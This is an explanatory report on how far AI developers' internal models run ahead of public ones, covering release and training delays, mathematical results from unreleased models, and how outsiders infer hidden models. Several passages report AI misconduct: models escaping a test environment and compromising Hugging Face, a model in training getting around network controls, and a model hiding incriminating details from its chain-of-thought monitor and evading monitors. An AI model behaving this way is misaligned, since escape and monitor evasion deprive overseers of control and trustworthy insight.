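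These delays rarely kept Europeans from the best released model. The 71-day delay affected the web app for Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the day of the US release. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable.

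The causes of the delays are less certain than the delays themselves. A company that blames regulation may also have had an unfinished product, and public sources won't always show this. The study also provides little evidence about the gap between internal and public models, because it measures European delays from the US release and so leaves out models that haven't been released anywhere.

### Slowing the training instead of the release

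Developers sometimes delay training instead of release, which narrows the capability gap rather than widening it if they keep releasing models they have already finished. If internal capabilities normally improve by 15 ECI points a year, six weeks without progress would narrow the gap by up to about 1.7 points.

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026. In July, its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

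On 20 September, a model in training got around network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wants this documentation to develop into "safety cases", structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

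OpenAI described its wider requirements for research, internal deployment and release in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. According to IT之家, OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence of alignment throughout training would slow releases, but said it would make the company more confident about proceeding. The effect on the capability gap depends on when the checks take place. Checks during training delay both staff and customers, as does the alignment test that OpenAI requires models such as Astra to pass before internal use. Only the extra protections it requires between internal use and release make customers wait longer than staff.

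Anthropic has delayed both training and release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. The release delay widens the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, though the training delay limits how far the internal models can pull ahead.

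Outsiders can't easily verify a training delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 that month, so the delay hadn't visibly affected its products. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this sceptical blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something.

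### Revenue, investors, rivals and staff

An unreleased model earns no money, and the lost income grows with demand. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) claims that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission. The lost revenue from Mythos may have been smaller than it appears, since Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to sell unlimited access anyway.

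Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that it doesn't always, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

Investors now have a larger stake in these decisions. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Its shares nevertheless rose about 7% on the morning it announced the training delay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

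Competition discourages even short delays. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in arguing for common standards, which would let companies be careful without falling behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such arguments serve a company's interests, but they imply that a developer acting alone has a reason to end a delay. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

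In most available accounts, the need to recruit and keep staff pushes companies towards caution. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after candidates told them this. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Both accounts concern people who care about safety and may not describe AI engineers in general. If engineers want to work on the best-known models, recruitment could push companies towards faster releases.

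Developers also face some non-commercial pressure to release models. Models that can find security flaws are also useful to people who fix them, and most of these defenders must work without such a model while its developer restricts it. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

### Which reasons grow stronger as models improve

Dangerous capabilities are likely to justify more delays as models improve. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and only seven months later it rated Astra Critical. Governments will probably intervene more often for the same reason, since officials reportedly stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. But better safeguards can shorten delays, as they did for Astra. Restrictions also become harder to justify once defenders have patched their software or a rival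 has released a similar model.

A developer could need more time to establish that a model is safe even if the model behaves better than earlier ones, because checking alignment may become harder. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the later GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on honesty and staying within its task. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating details. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

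The effect of computing costs is less clear. A given level of ability may become cheaper to run, but new models can handle longer tasks, which use more computing power. Fear of copying should grow if a lead becomes more valuable, though a company gains little by hiding what close rivals will soon have too. Regulation, by contrast, has so far become less of a reason for regional delays. GovAI researchers found fewer delays over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the publicly released models was delayed or withheld in the EU or UK.

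Developers also face more pressure to sell as their models become more capable, because a better model is worth more to customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by selling their strongest models with restrictions on the most dangerous skills. If they continue, the capability gap could stay fairly small for ordinary office work and programming while growing in cybersecurity and biology.

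## Unreleased systems revealed by their results

Developers sometimes publish an unreleased model's results while keeping the model internal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this in July 2025 with results from a mathematics contest for school students. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and an Anthropic mathematician had done the same with results on two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such an announcement shows that an ability existed by a certain date, which makes it possible to measure how long the public then waited for it.

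A result is evidence of a system's abilities only if it is real. In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains a list of these problems had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake after outside mathematicians objected.

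### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had completely solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. The model worked within the students' time limits of two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning at once.

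The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers, but it also published the proofs, so anyone could check them. OpenAI said at the time that it didn't plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

The *result-to-release interval* is the time from such an announcement to the first general release of a model that does equally well under similar conditions. It starts later than the release interval defined earlier, because a developer must have a model before it can announce what the model did. It can also end with another company's model. For the Olympiad, there are at least three candidates for the end date:

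| Released model | Result on the 2025 problems | General release | Days after 19 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an elaborate checking procedure | five of six solved | before the contest | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, subscribers' version | bronze level | 1 August 2025 | 13 (but not equivalent) |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | five of six solved | 27 November 2025 | 131 |

DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an interval of 131 days, or 4.3 months. At 15 ECI points a year, that is a capability gap of about 5.4 points. This is close to the gap in the earlier example of steady releases, though one contest is weak evidence for either figure.

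The zero in the first row comes from a test by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang within days of the contest. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check and correct its own proofs repeatedly, and reported that it solved five problems. When the evaluation project MathArena tested the same model with a simpler set-up, it scored only about 13 points, too few even for a bronze medal. A model capable of gold was therefore arguably already on sale, but most users lacked the procedure for getting that result.

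DeepSeek's result has a different weakness. By November the problems and their solutions had been online for four months, so its model could have learned from them. Huang and Yang ruled this out for their own result by testing a model that Google had finished before the contest.

### The 2025 programming finals

The gap between internal and public models was much smaller at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025. University teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI announced on 17 September that its models had solved all 12 under the same time limit and that the contest's judging system had checked their programs. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

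GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, produced 11 of OpenAI's 12 solutions, and only the hardest problem needed an unreleased model. The announcement therefore revealed an internal lead of one problem in 12. OpenAI had already released a model that matched the best human team.

### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. The system uses Gemini models to write many variants of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google said that by then a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve had been running in its data centres for over a year, and that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by 1%.

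Outsiders can check AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, though not the savings inside Google. For example, anyone can work through its algorithm for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers and confirm that it uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025, about seven months after announcing it and more than a year and a half after first using it internally. Outside programmers published open-source imitations within weeks of the announcement. The Gemini models that AlphaEvolve used at the time of the announcement were not secret, so Google's lead was mostly in the scaffold and in having thought of it first.

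### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether these equations can break down, with a smooth flow reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the internal model behind the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which OpenAI had begun releasing five days earlier.

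OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it assigned groups of agents to all the open ones and some easier questions. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in its group. Nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups.

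The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

Few customers could pay for a run like this. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone, or roughly 13 million each. A single agent would have needed about 880,000 hours, or 100 years, to do the same work. The Guardian put the cost at $15 million, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. OpenAI hasn't reported what the same number of Astra agents could do with the same help, so it's unclear how much of the achievement came from better weights.

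The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related fluid problems. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI used the route that he and Alpöge had been following with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it and says the proofs differ significantly, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Even if OpenAI copied nothing, it learned from the rumour that the problem might be within reach.

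NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. In late November the proof still appeared correct but had not been fully vetted, according to an AFP story in HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result of their own.

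### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI said later in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, but the company didn't name the problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in geometry.

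These results needed far less computing power than the Navier–Stokes result. They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each, and most followed one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions include two of the most striking results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

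The three-hour average appears to cover only the results OpenAI selected. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each published family. If every attempt took three hours, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. That is still little time for research mathematics, so the manuscripts are better evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof of what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

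OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland therefore wants people to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. His remark, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, is about how the model found the proofs. Mathematicians can still check the proofs without access to the model.

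That checking is incomplete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then. Human experts have worked through the proof of the partial Riemann result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The other results range from machine-checked to barely examined, so the total of 722 is a poor measure of what the model achieved.

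### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some simple exceptions, all the function's zeros (the inputs for which its value is zero) have a real part of exactly 1/2. Unreleased models contributed to three results on these zeros in under 15 weeks:

- On 10 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised a lower bound on the share of zeros that lie where Riemann predicted from 41.6% to 67.2%.
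- On 6 October, OpenAI's manuscripts included a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8.
- On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude.

Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some outside forecasters had until recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that in October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested humans and AI might solve it by 2050.

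Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and had the proof late on 15 November. He chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. The older proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

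The result is therefore evidence of what a leading mathematician and an internal model can do together. A less expert user might have made no progress with the same model. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing The Washington Post, reports that it is also unclear how much computing power the work took.

Although no human fully understands the proof yet, it has had the most thorough checking of any of these mathematical claims. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, and volunteers verified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for "full confidence" in the proof:

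1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

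In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. One independent checker went through the proof in less than half an hour. The proof could be wrong only if all these programs share a flaw, which is very unlikely.

The communities' statement covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute's rules predate AI, so it hasn't decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

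Which model Alpöge used is less certain. His announcement didn't name a version of Claude, though later reports describe the model as internal or unreleased. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, while he was still working on the proof. He may have used an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2, in which case customers already had nearly the same weights when he announced the result. If he used a newer research model, customers may not have an equivalent yet.

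### Intervals that are still open

No generally released model is known to have matched any of the three mathematical achievements of autumn 2026. Their intervals therefore have only a minimum length so far:

| Result | Announced | State of checking | Result-to-release interval on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September 2026 | appears correct, not fully vetted | at least 84 days |
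| 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | mixed, three withdrawn | at least 56 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | certified by several independent checkers | at least 11 days, if the model was unreleased |

These minimums are still shorter than the 131 days for the Olympiad, so they don't show that the public now waits longer. They also assume that nobody has overlooked an equivalent public model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it may be close to the September model in mathematical ability. But Business Today, relaying an Axios report, describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones.

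Settling the question would require testing a released model on other problems of similar difficulty without published solutions, because a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis next year may have been trained on Alpöge's proof. The test would also need a comparable budget. Giving the model three hours per problem would be a fair comparison with most of the 722 manuscripts, but not with the work of 10,000 agents.

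### What announced results cannot show

Companies choose which results to announce and when. The 722 manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce his proof, then waited five days, until the day after the company's stock market debut. Google used AlphaEvolve's scheduling method for over a year before announcing the system. A period without announcements is therefore weak evidence that internal models have stopped improving.

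Published failures also don't show where a model's limits are. OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium problem in September and solved only Navier–Stokes, but staff took agents off the others as soon as it looked promising. An Anthropic model settled one of the others, the Riemann hypothesis, ten weeks later. That doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead, because OpenAI had given the problem a few days and Alpöge gave it six weeks.

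Some of the systems were never meant as products. Harmonic's system Aristotle also won Olympiad gold in July 2025, using Lean, according to a timeline on the Lean website. A developer can build such a system for one kind of problem without having a better general model. If the developer never releases the system, the result-to-release interval stays open until another model matches the result, even if customers would have had little use for the original.

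Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, a large lead in mathematics would be weak evidence of a lead in other skills. The newsletter also points out that the mathematical optimisation needed to improve AI models resembles this work, so even a narrow lead could speed up automated AI research.

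Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the manuscripts, has asked developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that the scientific community can't use. Mathematicians have good reasons for the request, since they have to interpret proofs from a system they can't query. But if developers agreed to it without releasing their models sooner, the public would lose one of its few ways of learning what those models can do.

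## What outsiders can infer from traces

Developers publish results from only some of their unreleased models. Outsiders learn about the rest from traces, such as an unnamed chatbot on a public website, a leaked draft or a remark in an interview. A trace that shows a model exists often doesn't indicate roughly how many weights it has or how capable it is.

### Anonymous models on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers can test unreleased models there under anonymous labels. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, counted a model as unreleased if its weights weren't open and no public service offered it. Under the current rules, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on such a model, sends the results privately to the developer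 and takes the model down. Outsiders can therefore read an unreleased model's answers but can't see its rating.

The best-known case began on 28 April 2024, when people noticed a model called "gpt2-chatbot" on the site. Users could choose it in the side-by-side mode but could send it only eight prompts a day, according to an Ars Technica report in Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts*. They pooled their findings on social media.

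Several clues suggested that gpt2-chatbot came from OpenAI. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) published what appeared to be the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's text. The prompt described the model as ChatGPT, built by OpenAI on the GPT-4 architecture. Testers also found signs that the model split text into tokens the way OpenAI's models do. Sam Altman then posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2".

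None of this was conclusive. The Stanford researcher Andrew Gao pointed out in VentureBeat's *Mysterious gpt2-chatbot AI model baffles experts* that many developers train models on conversations with ChatGPT, and that those models may also claim that OpenAI made them. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) raised the possibility that a little-known group had released the model to attract attention.

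Testers broadly agreed on the model's ability. Gao judged it at least as good as GPT-4 and reported that it had solved an International Mathematical Olympiad problem on the first try. An engineer at a coding company said it beat the latest GPT-4 and Claude Opus on all the coding prompts his company used to test new models. Testers disagreed about how often it made up facts. Willison thought it did so less often than GPT-4 Turbo, while others thought it did so more often. Willison's best guess was that the model was a preview of "GPT 4.5", because the improvement seemed too small for GPT-5.

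The site withdrew gpt2-chatbot on 30 April because of "unexpectedly high traffic", according to Landymore's *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears*. Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Mysteriously Returns in the Middle of the Night* reported that two variants appeared about a week later, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Willison's *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (2024) explained that an error message on 7 May exposed details of OpenAI's platform, confirming that OpenAI had made the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, and William Fedus, then a researcher there, said the company had been testing a version of it as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. The original gpt2-chatbot was probably an earlier version.

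The testers identified the right developer and judged the model's ability roughly correctly, but they got its name wrong. Anyone who took the better answers as a sign of a bigger model was probably wrong too, because GPT-4o had about 200 billion weights by a later outside estimate, roughly a ninth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The mystery model appeared only 15 days before its release. Anonymous tests tend to reveal models close to release, because a developer has more reason to seek public feedback on a model it plans to sell than on one it wants to hide.

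Counting anonymous models would greatly overstate how many systems a company has. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in one month before Llama 4's release. These were most likely candidates for one product family, not 27 separate advances. Developers don't have to publish every model they test, and the version on the public leaderboard may differ from the one customers get.

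Private testing can also make a released model look better than it is. With 1,000 votes split about evenly, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about 3 points too high. Singh and colleagues also object that a few large companies do most of this testing. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many variants as they have capacity for. That answers the charge of favouritism, but publishing only the best of many scores still inflates the result.

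### The leaked drafts on Claude Mythos

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. Its content management system made uploaded files public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the documents included two versions of a launch announcement that differed only in the model's name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other. The subtitle of the Capybara version still used the name "Claude Mythos".

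Anthropic called the documents early drafts but confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model, "the most capable we've built to date". This made the leak unusually strong evidence. Most of the drafts' claims can now be compared with what Anthropic published on 7 April and afterwards:

| Claim in the drafts | What became known |
|---|---|
| Larger than any Opus model | Anthropic has not published the number of weights |
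| "Dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 | 97.6% against 42.3% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad |
| Far ahead of other models in hacking | 72% success in a Firefox test, against under 1% for Opus 4.6 |
| Very expensive to run | Five times the price of Opus 4.6 |
| Early access for security work, then gradually wider access | Early access came as planned, but this version never had a general release |

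The drafts were right about the model wherever there is evidence to check, but less reliable about the release, which depended on decisions Anthropic had yet to make. The Olympiad and Firefox scores also come from Anthropic, though, so they don't confirm the drafts independently. Outsiders reading the drafts in March had no way to tell whether they exaggerated a weaker model's abilities, as advertising copy can.

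The public learned of the model through the leak only two weeks or less before the official announcement, after Anthropic's staff had already been using it for about a month. The leaked drafts also didn't establish when training ended, because their subtitle described training as finished while the company's spokesperson said Anthropic was still developing the model.

### Chips, training schedules and benchmark trends

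Outsiders can estimate how large a model a company could train from the number of chips it has. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The run performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. A common rule for getting the most capable model from a training run is about 20 tokens per weight, which here gives a model with about 1.6 trillion weights. But a developer may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run afterwards. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give GPT-4o and Meta's Llama as examples. With 200 tokens per weight, the same run would produce a model with only about 0.5 trillion weights. So even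 an outsider who knows the exact number of chips can infer only a loose upper limit on the model's size.

The number of chips a developer has can be a poor guide to the size of a particular training run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips of three related types. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* corrects his earlier claim that they were all H100s and puts their cost at around $1 billion. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on training its V3 model.

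A large stock of chips isn't evidence of a hidden model. Amodei writes that companies have far more chips than they need to train their main models. They use the rest for research and sometimes for larger models that aren't ready or take more than one attempt. He doesn't expect every large training run to produce a strong model.

Training schedules can help to date a model. In the same essay, from January 2025, Amodei says that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, or between about January and April 2024. Anthropic released the first version in June, two to five months later. If he meant the improved version released in October, the wait would be six to nine months. He also doesn't say whether "training" includes post-training. Even a fairly precise remark from a chief executive leaves a range of two to nine months between training and release.

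Extrapolating benchmark scores is the easiest method and the least informative. It converts an assumed lead into an estimated capability gap. Fable 5.2 set the ECI record with 174 points on 9 November 2026. At 15 points a year, a developer with a two-month lead over that release would have had an internal model at about 176.5, and one with a six-month lead would have had a model at about 181.5. The trend in public scores is consistent with both, so outsiders need other evidence to estimate the length of the lead.

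### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic's Claude 3 family came in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Sonnet in the middle. Many people expected Anthropic to release Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of 2024. On 22 October, Anthropic instead released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and readers soon noticed that its website no longer mentioned 3.5 Opus. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* describes the rumours that followed. Some people thought Anthropic had scrapped 3.5 Opus, and others thought the new Sonnet was a version saved partway through a failed attempt to train 3.5 Opus.

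Amodei said on a podcast on 11 November that Anthropic still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but wouldn't give a date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost warranted. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Anthropic had changed its website to show only available and benchmarked models, according to an extract posted by Willison (2024).

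SemiAnalysis gave a different account in December. According to Patel and colleagues, 3.5 Opus had "performed well" and improved as much as its scale predicted, but Anthropic had found a better use for it than selling it. The company used it to improve the smaller Sonnet, a technique known as distillation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The large model writes answers to many tasks, and the developer discards those that fail tests or that a judging model rates poorly.
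2. The developer trains the small model on the remaining answers.
3. The large model can also help to score the small model's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

Customers then get much of the improvement at the running cost of the small model. The new Sonnet fitted this pattern, since it cost about the same to run as the old one but performed much better. But better training data or more reinforcement learning could have the same effect without distillation, and Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic also used data from its users.

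Amodei seemed to contradict SemiAnalysis in his January essay, where he denied that a bigger or costlier model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interprets this denial as covering training data from 3.5 Opus. But SemiAnalysis's claim was about the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, and it is unclear whether Amodei meant that version or the June one. He says elsewhere in the essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which is correct only for the June version, but he also says he is correcting "some rumors", and the prominent rumour was about the October version.

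The accounts agree that the model existed, or at least that Anthropic was working on it. Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis also agree that it was expensive for what it offered, but they disagree about whether it performed below expectations. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* suggests that the results could have been disappointing and the model still useful as a teacher. The newsletter argues that Anthropic would have sold a dramatically better model at a high price, much as OpenAI had begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now, because in 2026 Anthropic had a dramatically better model, Mythos Preview, and kept it from general users.

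Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. The next Opus it sold was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. No published test result shows how good 3.5 Opus was, so the case is evidence of a hidden model but not of a large capability gap.

Outsiders can estimate the size of a model on sale from its speed. To produce each token, the chips must read the weights in use from memory. If those weights take up 400 gigabytes and the chips together read 32,000 gigabytes a second, the model can produce at most about 80 tokens a second for one user. An outsider who measures the speed and guesses the hardware can work backwards. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion weights, and said he could easily be off by a factor of two, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. This method can't measure an unreleased teacher model, because outsiders can't observe its speed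 or price.

In January 2025, the blog The Algorithmic Bridge proposed that OpenAI already had GPT-5 and was keeping it internal to train smaller models. The blogger called the idea "pure speculation", and nobody seems to have confirmed it since. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had access to it from 10 July, four weeks before the release. The model must have existed for some time before METR got it, but that doesn't show that OpenAI had it in January.

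### How the methods rank

Leaked documents that the developer confirms are the best of these sources, and benchmark trends are the worst. The ranking below depends on a few famous cases. People remember a leak that proved correct more readily than an anonymous model that turned out to be insignificant, so false alarms are probably more common than these cases suggest.

| Rank | Method | Existence | Rough size | Actual ability | False alarms |
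|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaked documents | Strong if confirmed | Relative to older models | The developer's own claims | None in the Mythos case, except about the release plan |
| 2 | Anonymous public tests | Strong | None | Direct but brief | Wrong guesses about names, and many variants of one model |
| 3 | Staff remarks and unnamed sources | Fairly strong | Occasional hints | Vague or conflicting | Several |
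| 4 | Computing power and schedules | Weak | Loose upper limit | Very weak | Likely if people treat capacity as proof of a model |
| 5 | Price and behaviour of public models | Weak | Only for the public model | Very weak | Frequent speculation, little of it confirmed |
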